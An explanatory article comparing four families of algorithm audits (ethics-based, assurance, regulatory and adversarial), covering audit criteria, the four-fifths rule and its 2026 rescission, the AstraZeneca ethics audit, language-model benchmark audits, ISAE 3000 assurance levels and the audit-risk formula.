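# Ethics-based, assurance, regulatory and adversarial audits of algorithms compared

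## What an algorithm audit is and how the four families differ

An algorithm audit examines an automated system, or the organisation that runs it, against some standard. The system may rank job applicants, recommend videos, recognise faces or estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Companies commission audits of their own products, and governments carry them out or require them by law. Journalists, academics and campaign groups also run audits, usually without asking the company's permission. Most audits fall into four families (ethics-based, assurance, regulatory and adversarial), which differ a good deal in what they can establish.

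Definitions of "audit" vary in strictness. The loosest is in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by four UK regulators, where "audit" covers any assessment of an algorithmic system, from a reading of governance policies to tests of data and models. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines an audit more narrowly as a systematic evaluation of a system, usually to determine whether it meets criteria set in advance. Verma, Padh and Thelisson's *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds that the evaluation must be independent and based on evidence. Taken literally, the independence requirement would rule out a company's audits of itself, yet the paper goes on to discuss these as "internal audits".

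### Criteria, evidence and opinion

The auditee is the organisation whose system or practices are examined, and the audit criteria are the stated conditions against which the auditor judges it. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) require each criterion to be something an auditor can verify or observe, and to allow an unambiguous opinion based on evidence the auditor can obtain during the audit. "The tool treats applicants fairly" fails this test because two careful auditors could read the same records and disagree. "The company has calculated how often the tool advances men and women, using last year's applicants" passes, though it covers much less.

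Evidence is whatever the auditor uses to decide whether the system meets the criteria: documents, logs, interviews with staff, test results, or outputs the auditor collected by submitting inputs. The opinion is the auditor's judgement on that evidence. Some audits end in a formal opinion, while others end in recommendations to managers or a published finding.

A small example shows how these parts fit together. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances, so the rates are 50% and 40%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

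women's impact ratio = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

The men have a ratio of 1 by construction because they have the highest selection rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure puts a group at a disadvantage. The women's ratio is exactly 0.8, so it is not below the threshold. If the tool had advanced 39 women, their ratio would have been 0.78.

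Calculating the 0.8 is a model evaluation, which measures how a system behaves. The number becomes audit evidence once an auditor compares it with a criterion and draws a conclusion they are prepared to defend. The distinction between evaluation and audit is not always clear. Lam and colleagues, for example, classify the model evaluations that a US Federal Reserve supervisory letter requires as internal audits.

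The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted jointly in 1978. Its threshold is a regulatory choice, not a product of the measurement, and regulators can withdraw it. According to the National Law Review (2026), the Guidelines also require an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact to show that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A low ratio therefore does not by itself establish that the procedure is unlawful.

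In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. On 8 December the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards, including the four-fifths rule (TrustList, *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, 2026; SHRM, *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines*, 2026). The National Law Review noted before the vote that the government's regulatory agenda projected the change would take effect in January 2027, and that the EEOC's summary of the plan left other agencies free to keep applying the Guidelines. Employers also remain liable under Title VII for disparate impact, meaning neutral-looking policies that fall disproportionately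 on a protected group. An auditor can still calculate the women's ratio as before, but the 0.8 threshold has less official authority, so an auditor who uses it as a criterion needs to justify it more fully.

### How an audit differs from an impact assessment

An impact assessment broadly examines what a system might do, and to whom. Lam and colleagues describe its output as open-ended, such as a prioritized list of risks. They say an audit has to reach a definite result, such as a pass or a fail, so that its readers can act on it. In the screening example, an impact assessment might examine whether applicants with disabilities can complete the test at all, which a comparison of men with women would not show.

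Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Outsider Oversight* that the organisation running the system normally carries out the assessment itself. Canadian federal institutions, for instance, must assess an automated decision system before putting it into production. Cen and Alur describe this assessment as a questionnaire with 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation.

The literature does not always distinguish audits from assessments consistently. Cen and Alur include the Canadian questionnaire in a table of laws that require audits, next to the data protection impact assessments of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Raji and colleagues give as an example of a third-party audit the human rights impact assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, for which the company engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility in 2018. A document's title is thus a poor guide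 to what it contains, and its criteria are more useful. If it has no condition that the system could have failed, it is an assessment.

### Two roots: financial auditing and tests for discrimination

In a financial audit, an auditor examines a company's accounts and gives investors, lenders and regulators assurance that the statements are reliable and conform to accounting standards. These groups cannot inspect the books themselves. Similarly, the developer of an algorithm knows more about it than the company that buys it, and both know more than the regulator or the person whose application the algorithm rejects. Lam and colleagues model their framework on financial auditing for this reason.

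The institutions around financial auditing have been harder to copy. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum found in 2022 that, outside heavily regulated sectors such as health and aviation, algorithm auditing lacked specific rules and standards, and that auditors could enter the market without a quality check. The Forum concluded that without agreed standards, an audit can provide only advice, not assurance.

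The other origin of the algorithm audit is the "audit study" in social science, which government economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. The basic design is a paired test, in which two applicants who match on everything relevant except race approach landlords or employers. In the written version, researchers send out equivalent résumés and vary only the name, with "Emily" on some and "Lakisha" on others. Because they assign the names at random, they can attribute a difference in replies to the race that the name signals. Tests with live actors isolate the effect of race less well, since any two people differ in other ways too. In either version the employer must not know about the test, so researchers do not ask for consent, which they justify by the importance of the evidence.

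*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying this method to online platforms. It opens with a much older case, that of SABRE, a computer system owned by American Airlines that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. American's employees learned that users tended to choose the first flight on the screen, and the company arranged the display so that its own flights often came first, even when they were longer and more expensive. Competitors and travel agents noticed, and after antitrust investigations, US regulators ruled in 1984 that a reservation system had to disclose its ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

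Few algorithms since then have come with such a duty of disclosure. A user who gets one odd result cannot tell whether it is part of a pattern, particularly where a platform personalises what it shows. Sandvig and colleagues therefore argued for systematic testing across many queries and many kinds of user. They also noted that the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, and no single landlord mattered much, whereas an audit of an algorithm usually targets one named platform, which has a reputation to defend.

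Much of the confusion about what an algorithm audit should look like comes from its two origins, financial auditing and discrimination testing. Assurance audits follow financial auditing, in which the auditor works with the auditee's consent, reads its records and issues an opinion for others to rely on. Adversarial audits follow discrimination testing, in which the tester works covertly and reports differences in treatment.

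### Who carries out the audit

An internal auditor works for the auditee. Raji and colleagues note that many corporate AI ethics teams fill this role. A contracted auditor is an outside person or firm that the auditee hires. For example, Facebook hired Business for Social Responsibility.

An outside auditor has no contract with the organisation it audits. In 2021, for example, the Wall Street Journal set up 100 bots to watch TikTok videos and recorded what the app then recommended to them. A public inspector audits under legal powers. Officials of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, for example, inspected the algorithms of the hotel-comparison site Trivago and found that its ranking favoured hotels that paid it higher commissions. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum cites both cases.

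These names describe who pays the auditor and what legal powers the auditor has. The more common terms, "external", "second-party" and "third-party", do not do this reliably, because authors define them in incompatible ways. For example, if a software company pays a consultancy to audit its product, Cen and Alur would call the consultancy an external auditor, because they use "external" for auditors the auditee hired and "third-party" for auditors it did not hire. Raji and colleagues reserve "external" for people with no employment or contractual tie to the auditee, so the same consultancy would count as internal oversight. The Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* defines work by independent auditors in collaboration with the developers as an "internal" or "second-party" audit. Lam and colleagues would accept the consultancy as external if rigorous safeguards against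 conflicts of interest were in place.

### The four families compared

The table gives the typical form of each family. Black-box access means the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, and nothing more.

| Family | Who audits | Typical access | Standard | Output | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics-based | Internal auditor, or a contracted auditor working with the auditee | Broad but voluntary: staff, documents, sometimes code and models | Ethical principles, often the auditee's own | Findings and recommendations | The auditee's managers and developers; sometimes the public |
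| Assurance | Contracted auditor, with safeguards for independence | Formal, on terms in the contract: records, test results, sometimes the system itself | Fixed criteria drawn from a law or a published standard | Formal opinion on whether the auditee meets the criteria | Customers, investors, regulators and others who rely on the opinion |
| Regulatory | Public inspector, or another auditor whom a law requires | Legal power to demand information, or whatever the law obliges the auditee to provide | Legal duties | Finding on compliance, or a report that the law requires | The authority, the courts, and the public where the law requires publication |
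| Adversarial | Outside auditor | Black-box access at most, plus public records and users' accounts of their experience | Law, social norms or the auditee's public claims, as the auditor chooses | Published evidence of particular faults or harms | The public, affected groups, the press and regulators |

The families also differ in timing. The Eticas Foundation points out that an adversarial auditor has to wait until a system is in use and its effects are visible. An auditor who works with the developers can examine the system before release, when changes are cheaper and the system has not yet harmed anyone.

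Real audits often mix these features. New York City's hiring law requires independent bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. Such an audit is regulatory in origin, but the firm conducting it may work as an assurance auditor, and Lam and colleagues have used their framework this way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits every year, and it also gives researchers special access to data. Researchers who use this access have no contract with the platform and do not need its goodwill, but they can see more than an adversarial auditor normally would.

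One kind of audit can also change another. Raji and colleagues report that the US standards agency, NIST, did not measure demographic differences in its regular tests of face recognition software before 2019. It began to do so only after *Gender Shades*, an adversarial audit by the campaign group Algorithmic Justice League, had drawn attention to the subject. To judge what a particular audit is worth, a reader therefore needs the entries in the other columns as well as the family name.

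### Whether an audit requires formal access

Some specialists would not count adversarial audits as audits. Raji and colleagues remark that oversight by non-profits, journalists and academics is "not conventionally considered" auditing, even though they regard this work as critical to discovering faults in AI systems. Lam and colleagues follow the same convention and require formal access for their own audits. They also give a reason based on purpose, which is that an audit on the financial model exists to give outsiders comfort, meaning grounds for relying on the auditee, while an adversarial investigator sets out to expose a fault.

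In ordinary usage, however, "audit" also covers investigations by journalists and researchers. Verma and colleagues use the word for the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Raji and colleagues themselves write of the "Gender Shades audit". Lam and colleagues acknowledge that journalists tend to call such work "analyses" or "investigations", while researchers widely cite it as exemplary auditing.

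The disagreement is partly about words and partly about what an outsider's evidence can support. If an outside auditor submits matched applications to a hiring tool and finds that it advances far fewer women than men, the auditor has compared the tool's behaviour with a standard chosen in advance, using evidence that others can check. That meets Cen and Alur's definition of an audit. Finding no difference would support a much weaker conclusion, because a fault may lie in a part of the system that the test didn't reach. The Eticas Foundation, which promotes adversarial audits, accepts this limit and does not present them as comprehensive or conclusive assessments of a system. It seems right to call this work auditing, provided that nobody mistakes it for assurance.

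## Ethics-based audits against stated principles

An ethics-based audit starts from ethical principles such as fairness and transparency. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) cites a count of at least 63 initiatives that had issued such principles, along with the criticism that the principles are vague. An auditor cannot check a system for fairness until someone has decided what fairness requires of that system.

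### From a principle to a judgement

An ethics-based audit has five steps: principle, interpretation, indicator, evidence and judgement. One of the invented cases in Raji and colleagues is simple enough to illustrate all five. A photo booth company wants software that triggers the camera when it detects a smile. The consultancy building the software has adopted five AI principles, including one on justice, fairness and non-discrimination.

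That principle does not mention photo booths, so the auditor first has to interpret it for this use. It could mean that the camera should respond equally well to everyone who smiles. It could also mean that every customer should get a picture, which is more demanding because some people do not smile the way the software expects. Raji and colleagues mention autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling.

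If the auditor adopts the narrower reading, a suitable indicator is the share of smiles that trigger the camera, measured separately for younger and older customers. The age split is worth testing because 77.8% of the faces in the example's image collection belong to people aged 45 or under. To gather evidence, the auditor tests the camera on 500 smiling people in each age group. If it fires for 475 of the younger people and 400 of the older ones (invented figures), the rates are 95% and 80%, a gap of 15 percentage points.

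The principle sets no threshold, so whether 15 points is too much is a matter of judgement. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to parity is close enough. Safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, and the paper suggests that similar standards could be developed for ethics, but it offers none. If the consultancy had set a tolerance of five points before the test, the auditor could report a failure. Without one, the auditor can only argue that the gap is too wide, which the consultancy can dispute.

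The choice of interpretation also affects the remedy. Retraining the software on older faces might close the measured gap, but it would not help a customer who does not smile. A manual button would help both groups. An auditor of a more complicated system has more definitions of fairness to choose from, and picking one already settles part of the ethical question. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) points to a list of more than 20 fairness metrics and notes that some definitions of fairness are mutually exclusive.

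### An internal audit in five stages

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, propose a procedure for internal auditors to follow while a product is in development. Each of its five stages produces documents that feed into a final report.

| Stage | Documents |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Statement of the principles that apply; product requirements document; ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
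| Mapping | Stakeholder map and contact list; map of the development process; overview of the engineering system; review of the design history; interview transcripts or a report on fieldwork |
| Artifact collection | Checklist of required documents; datasheets for the data; model cards for the models |
| Testing | Results of adversarial tests; ethical risk analysis chart |
| Reflection | Final risk analysis; mitigation plan; algorithmic design history file; audit summary report |

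During scoping, the auditors study what the product team intends and ask who could be affected. They hardly interact with the system itself. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review, because developers may not notice their own assumptions.

In the mapping stage, the auditors identify who worked on the product and interview the engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each. In the paper's second invented case, a tool that screens reports of child abuse, a false alarm may separate a family that could have recovered, and a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. Reducing one kind of error often increases the other, so the team has to decide which matters more. The auditors use the interviews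 to make such value judgements explicit.

During artifact collection, auditors mostly look for documents such as datasheets, which record how the team gathered its data, and model cards, which describe a model's intended use and its performance for different groups. If documents are missing, the auditors may require the product team to write them or may do so themselves. A document written at that point can help describe the system, but it is weaker evidence of what the team considered when it made its decisions.

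The auditors base their tests on the list of possible failures. For the photo booth, they would feed the detector images designed to confuse it. For the screening tool, they would submit varied family profiles to see whether the model has learned biased associations with race or social class. They then rate each risk high, medium or low by combining its likelihood and severity. They estimate likelihood from the tests and take severity from the impact assessment and the interviews.

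In the reflection stage, auditors and engineers compare the results with the principles and agree on a mitigation plan. The consultancy might go ahead with the smile detector after retraining it on more varied faces and switching the automatic trigger off by default. It might delay or cancel the screening tool. The design history file collects the documents so that a later reader can reconstruct the main decisions, and the summary report condenses them.

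Both cases are invented, so the paper shows how the procedure would run but not that it catches faults a product team would otherwise miss. It also leaves companies to decide which systems to audit, so a company could follow all five stages for the photo booth and never audit the screening tool.

### Scoring a system against people's interests

Brown, Davidovic and Hasan, in *The algorithm audit* (2021), propose a scoring instrument that starts instead with the people a system affects. The auditor lists these stakeholders and their interests, then scores the system on 13 metrics covering bias, effectiveness, transparency, direct impacts, and security and access. The auditor also uses a "relevancy matrix" to rate how much a poor score on each metric would threaten each interest.

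Their example is software that grades student essays. The matrix below covers two of a student's interests and two of the metrics.

| Student's interest | Relevance of societal bias | Relevance of transparency about data use |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low | High |
| Non-discrimination | High | Medium |

Bias in the grades has little effect on a student's privacy, but secrecy about what happens to the essays matters a great deal. The "medium" rating reflects the possibility that the vendor uses student data to update the software, which could make an existing bias worse.

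Each result is a pair: the metric score, then its relevance to the interest being assessed. If the grader performs badly on societal bias, the result for non-discrimination is (low, high), which indicates a likely harm. The same weakness gives (low, low) for privacy, so the auditor can give it less attention there. A regulator would look for (low, high) pairs among the interests it has authority to protect, while a vendor managing its own risks would want an explanation of every such pair.

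Brown and colleagues count the practices surrounding an algorithm as part of it. The harm from a loan-risk score, for instance, may depend on what a loan officer does with it, so the same software can do well in one bank and badly in another. The instrument also separates how well a system performs from how much that performance matters, so a reader can accept the test results but dispute the weighting.

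The scores are the weak point because they need standard rubrics that do not yet exist. Brown and colleagues call their framework a sketch that needs further development before use. Without such rubrics, two careful auditors could rate the same cell differently, one "medium" and the other "high". Davidovic later worked on the assurance framework of Lam and colleagues, which rules out criteria that leave that much room for interpretation.

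### The AstraZeneca audit

Few researchers have observed a real ethics-based audit from the inside. Mökander and Floridi followed one for 12 months at AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company with more than 76,000 employees. In November 2020 the company published principles for its use of data and AI, which should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. It turned each principle into commitments in a compliance document. Under fairness, for example, it promised to "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets".

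The AstraZeneca audit took 14 weeks in the last quarter of 2021. The company's internal audit function coordinated the work, and a professional services firm, which the researchers agreed not to name, carried it out. The firm reviewed governance across the company and then examined selected AI projects in more depth. It interviewed staff and read sample documents, but did not test any AI system or inspect code, datasets or outputs in detail. Even this relatively light audit took about 2,000 person-hours, or roughly four people working full time throughout.

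Mökander and Floridi sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca was funding Mökander's doctorate, and they disclose this as a limitation. Their favourable view of process audits therefore deserves some caution, although they are frank about the difficulties.

The first difficulty was deciding what counted as AI. Internal audit staff worried that a narrow definition would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians thought a broad one would burden routine work. "We are not doing any AI projects," one manager objected, describing the work as large-scale analytics with standard statistical techniques. AstraZeneca settled the scope with examples instead of a definition. A t-test (a statistical comparison of two averages) was out of scope when analysts used it in data analysis, but an automated test that sorted patients into different arms of a clinical trial was in scope.

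This approach left the company without a full inventory of its AI systems, and the auditors had to rely on the business to identify projects for in-depth review. That seems a more serious limitation than the lack of a definition, because auditors who cannot choose the sample themselves cannot know whether the projects left out resemble the ones examined.

AstraZeneca's business areas also operated independently and understood risk differently. Research staff tended to think of risks to patients, while commercial staff tended to think of financial and contractual risks. The company had spent more than six months writing the principles and another year introducing them, yet people in parts of it still did not know about the compliance document at the time of the audit.

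Software from suppliers caused a further problem. To check the commitment on datasets, the auditors asked how staff had collected and cleaned the data. This worked for systems that AstraZeneca had trained itself. For one supplier's system, an employee had asked the external partner for the data and failed to get it, so the auditors had no evidence to check against the principle. Mökander and Floridi warn that if ethical requirements apply only to in-house work, sensitive projects may move to outside partners.

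Some employees wondered what questions about documentation had to do with AI. Mökander and Floridi reply that a process audit needs less confidential data than a code review and can improve how a company builds future systems. They accept that it cannot verify the effects of self-learning systems over time. They found that the approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams, but they did not measure whether the audit changed any system's behaviour.

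The results went to decision-makers inside the company, which appears to be common. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), based on interviews with 34 people in seven countries, found that AI ethics audits tend to lack external reporting, robust stakeholder involvement and measurement of success.

### Auditing the answers of language models

*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) distinguishes process-oriented audits, which examine an organisation's governance, from technology-oriented audits, which examine what a system does with different inputs. The AstraZeneca audit was process-oriented. Language models are well suited to technology-oriented audits because an auditor can ask them moral questions and assess the replies. *SpecEval* (2025), for instance, checks whether a model's answers, and its verdicts when it acts as a judge, are consistent with its developer's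 published specification of how it should behave.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) shows how much such results depend on the criteria. It re-examines *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria. An automated judge decides whether a model's analysis of a dilemma meets each criterion. Even strong models had scored only about 60–75%, which looked like evidence of weak moral reasoning.

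Zhu and Lazar suspected that some criteria broke the benchmark's own instructions, which require each criterion to reflect what most good answers would include, without tying it to one line of argument. They had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas and propose a new wording for any that broke this rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposals. The two models rewrote 5,043 criteria, or 44%. When the judge rescored the answers of 13 models against the new wording, the mean rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points.

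Part of the explanation is that many of the original criteria combined several demands. A criterion might require an answer to identify a consideration and explain how it affects the conclusion, so an answer that did only the first got no credit. Zhu and Lazar also compared 5,181 pairs of criteria that made the same or a similar moral point, with one criterion in each pair written by a philosopher and the other by a model. The answers met 81.4% of the philosophers' criteria and 89.4% of the models'.

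Zhu and Lazar conclude that language models reason about morality considerably better than the benchmark suggested. Their results more firmly support a narrower conclusion, that the original verdict depended heavily on the wording of the criteria. More general criteria are easier to meet. After the rewriting, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, less than a point behind GPT-5.4, so the revised test may no longer distinguish well between models. The two models that revised the criteria were also among the 13 that benefited. Zhu and Lazar also point out that neither mean shows how the models compare with people, because nobody had given human experts the same task of analysing the dilemmas.

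Others can repeat an audit of a model's answers, often with only black-box access, but the result applies only to the model versions and prompts tested. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) collected 3,780 responses to variants of the trolley problem (whether to sacrifice one person to save several) and found that prompting models to reason explicitly often made them more decisive and increased their ethical divergence. A model that answers written dilemmas well may also still behave badly when it has to notice a moral problem for itself in the middle of another task.

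A model's answers can't show who approved its release or what the company does with complaints, but an audit of the organisation can examine both. However, the AstraZeneca auditors could have read every company policy without discovering a biased output. Mökander argues that a workable audit needs both organisational review and model testing, and Raji and colleagues' procedure combines interviews and documents with tests.

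### Vague principles that the auditee chooses

Critics of ethics-based audits complain that a vague principle can accommodate almost any conduct, and that an auditee that chooses its own principles can choose ones it already satisfies. AstraZeneca's commitments lend some support to the first complaint. A company that promises to "endeavour" to use inclusive datasets keeps its promise by trying, and it is hard to think of a finding that would clearly show a breach. The auditors also asked staff what evidence could determine whether a system was fair, so the auditee was helping to define the criterion during the audit. The second complaint is just as serious, because freedom to choose the standard makes audit-washing easier.

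Raji and colleagues answer that a company's principles can at least serve as a "North Star" for its auditors until more formal standards exist. That is a reason to start auditing, but it does not make the results of different audits comparable.

Open-ended review can find problems that existing rules don't cover. The AstraZeneca auditors avoided yes/no checklists, and one of them told the researchers that the richest information came from follow-up questions. In the photo booth case, an auditor who only had to compare age groups against a five-point tolerance would have had no reason to think about customers who do not smile. Detailed criteria can also be flawed, since nearly half of those in the MoReBench case broke the benchmark's own rule.

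This answer works for finding problems but not for ruling them out. If an open-ended review finds nothing, the system may be sound or the auditors may have asked the wrong questions, and an outside reader cannot tell which. It would be sensible to begin with open-ended review, use the findings to write specific criteria and tolerances, and only then run the tests. The auditee would still choose the criteria, but publishing them would let other people object to the choice.

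### What the results can support

A well-documented ethics-based audit can show what trade-off an organisation considered, what it decided and who was responsible. For the child abuse screening tool, the file could show that managers knew a lower threshold would catch more cases but also send investigators to more innocent families. It could also record which threshold they chose and why. Someone who thinks they chose wrongly would then know which decision to challenge and whom to hold to account.

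The same file would not establish that the tool is lawful. The AstraZeneca audit, for example, concerned what the company ought to do beyond existing law. A company can meet its own definition of fairness and still break a discrimination law that defines fairness differently. These audits also do not normally end in a formal opinion like the one an assurance audit provides.

Ethics-based audits also cannot establish the absence of harm. Mökander (2023) notes in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* that test conditions differ from real use and that nobody can anticipate all the indirect and long-term consequences of an automated decision. The auditors of the screening tool could estimate its false alarm rate before release, but someone would have to follow its cases after release to learn how many families were wrongly separated because of it.

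## Assurance audits against fixed criteria

People who rely on an assurance auditor's opinion usually cannot question the auditor or see the evidence, so the auditor has to settle the criteria before applying them. During the AstraZeneca audit, by contrast, the auditors were still asking staff how to tell whether a system was fair.

### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues call their version of an assurance audit a "criterion audit". An independent external auditor evaluates an algorithmic system against set criteria to determine whether the system meets the requirements of a "normative framework", such as a law or a published standard. The system must satisfy every criterion, so a tool that meets nine out of ten does not comply.

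The framework has four required features:

- The criteria are standardised and public, so that readers can see what the auditor checked.
- The audit measures compliance with a particular law or standard, or gives assurance against it. This keeps the scope narrow enough for comparison with other audits.
- The auditors have standardised training and accreditation, and work to professional standards of quality and ethics.
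- The auditor publishes the results, at least in a restricted form that protects the auditee's security and intellectual property.

The third feature is still largely an aspiration. Lam and colleagues say that algorithm auditors mostly learn on the job and have little guidance on borderline cases.

The procedure has five steps. Suppose a company that makes a hiring tool wants an opinion on a single criterion, that it has correctly calculated the tool's impact ratio for women from last year's applicants. In the scoping step, the auditor uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn how the tool works and whether the company has tested it for bias. The company then submits the applicant records and its calculation as evidence. The auditor forms a first opinion on whether this evidence would satisfy the criterion, and can ask for more documents or speak to employees.

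In the third step, the auditor checks whether the evidence, until now taken at face value, is true, for example by watching an employee repeat the calculation or by reading official communication logs. The auditor then reaches a final opinion and publishes it in a report, along with the result for each criterion and the overall outcome. The company may see the report before publication, but only to point out factual errors and material omissions. Finally, the system receives a certificate recording whether it passed or failed.

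A tool with an impact ratio of 0.5 could pass this audit, because the criterion concerns only whether the company calculated the ratio correctly. An auditor could fail the tool for its ratio only if the criteria set a minimum. Readers therefore need the criteria to interpret a certificate.

Readers also need to know what an audit's possible outcomes mean. Financial auditors have four standard opinions: unqualified (the accounts are fairly presented), qualified (they are fairly presented, with a stated exception), adverse (they are not fairly presented) and a disclaimer (the auditor could not form an opinion). Lam and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI, so a "pass" from one firm may mean something different from another firm's. The rules for audits under the EU's Digital Services Act do define three outcomes.

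### Who runs the tests

In a direct assessment, the auditor tests the system. For the hiring tool, the auditor would get access to it, run applications through it and calculate the selection rates. In an indirect verification, such as the procedure above, the company does the testing and the auditor checks whether it did so properly.

Lam and colleagues prefer indirect verification because it is more efficient, especially for a company with dozens or hundreds of algorithms and an internal audit team that already produces test reports. They also argue that it protects independence, because auditors who run the tests themselves may not judge their own work impartially. They acknowledge that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping, and that an auditor can combine the two.

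The efficiency argument is the stronger one. An auditor who runs a poor test may well fail to notice its faults, but a second auditor could review the work. With indirect verification, the company chooses what to test and which results to hand over, so a reviewer who sees only those results may not learn of an unfavourable test that the company left out. All the authors disclose that they work for a business that sells bias audits using this framework. They may well know the practical difficulties better than most academics, but they also benefit if clients and regulators accept the cheaper method.

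*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is accountants' general standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. It covers both "attestation engagements", in which someone other than the auditor measures the subject against the criteria, and "direct engagements", in which the auditor does the measuring. The IAASB wrote it mainly for attestation engagements, but auditors can adapt it to direct ones.

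### What makes a criterion suitable

Under ISAE 3000, an auditor may accept an assurance engagement only if the criteria are suitable and the intended users of the report will be able to see them. Suitable criteria have five characteristics. The examples in the last column are invented for a hiring tool.

| Characteristic | Meaning | A criterion that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps users make decisions | The tool has fewer than 50,000 lines of code |
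| Completeness | The criteria omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect users' decisions | The company reports selection rates by sex only, when buyers also need them by race |
| Reliability | Different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | The tool treats applicants fairly |
| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | The company reports the impact ratio for whichever month it chooses |
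| Understandability | Users can understand the result | The tool scores at least 0.7 on an index that the company does not explain |

The IAASB states that vague descriptions of expectations do not count as suitable criteria, which excludes many ethical principles as companies publish them.

Two suitable criteria can give different results. The IAASB uses the example of customer satisfaction, which one person might measure by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, and another by the number of repeat purchases within three months. A company could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Similarly, one auditor might calculate a hiring tool's selection rate from the applicants it sends to interview, and another from those the employer eventually hires.

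The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable, unless something indicates otherwise, if they come from law or if they come from a recognised expert body with a transparent process and are relevant to users. This presumption does not cover criteria that a company writes for its own audit, and the auditor may need to do more work to assess them. Where suitable criteria exist for only part of a subject, the auditor can give an opinion on that part, but may have to make clear in the report that the opinion does not cover the whole subject. For example, an auditor could give assurance on a hiring tool's selection rates without taking a position on whether the tool picks good employees.

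### Reasonable and limited assurance

The opinion must also convey how much checking the auditor did. ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively, for example that the company calculated its impact ratios in accordance with the criteria. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and states the conclusion negatively, for example that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the ratios are materially wrong.

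The second statement is weaker than it may sound, because it depends on how thoroughly the auditor looked. An auditor giving limited assurance may rely more on questioning staff, examine fewer items and use quarterly data where reasonable assurance would require monthly data. For limited assurance on the hiring tool, the auditor might ask how the company compiled its applicant records and check that the totals look plausible. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also examine the company's controls over the records, and might trace a sample back to the original applications.

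Even in a limited assurance engagement, if something suggests a material error, ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to do further work until they can either conclude that a material error is unlikely or establish that there is one.

Limited assurance ranges from just above the point where it adds something "clearly more than inconsequential" to users' confidence to just below reasonable assurance. The IAASB therefore requires the report to summarise what the auditor did. A criterion that is unsuitable for reasonable assurance is equally unsuitable for limited assurance.

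Reasonable assurance is still not certainty. Auditors test samples, company controls have limits, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

### The audit-risk formula

Accountants have a formula for how much testing they need. Its terms come from *AS 1101* (2010), a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors in the United States. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when the accounts contain a material error (one large enough to matter to their readers). Inherent risk is how susceptible an item is to such an error before controls are applied. Control risk is the risk that the company's controls will fail to prevent or catch the error, and detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures will also miss it.

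Southern Cross University's *Lakeside Case 3, DQ 8*, a teaching page for accounting students, gives the usual form of the model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The auditor chooses a target for audit risk, estimates the inherent and control risks, and solves for detection risk. With a target of 5%, an inherent risk of 80% and a control risk of 50%, the calculation is:

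maximum detection risk = 0.05 / (0.80 × 0.50) = 0.125, or 12.5%

If 100 companies each report an impact ratio, an inherent risk of 80% means that 80 of the reports would contain a material error without any checks. The companies' own controls catch half of these errors, which leaves 40. If at most five errors may go undetected, the auditor can miss no more than 12.5% of those 40.

The 5% is a share of all 100 audits, not of the clean opinions. If the auditor gives adverse opinions to the 35 companies whose errors are found, 65 clean opinions remain. Five of these, or 7.7%, are wrong.

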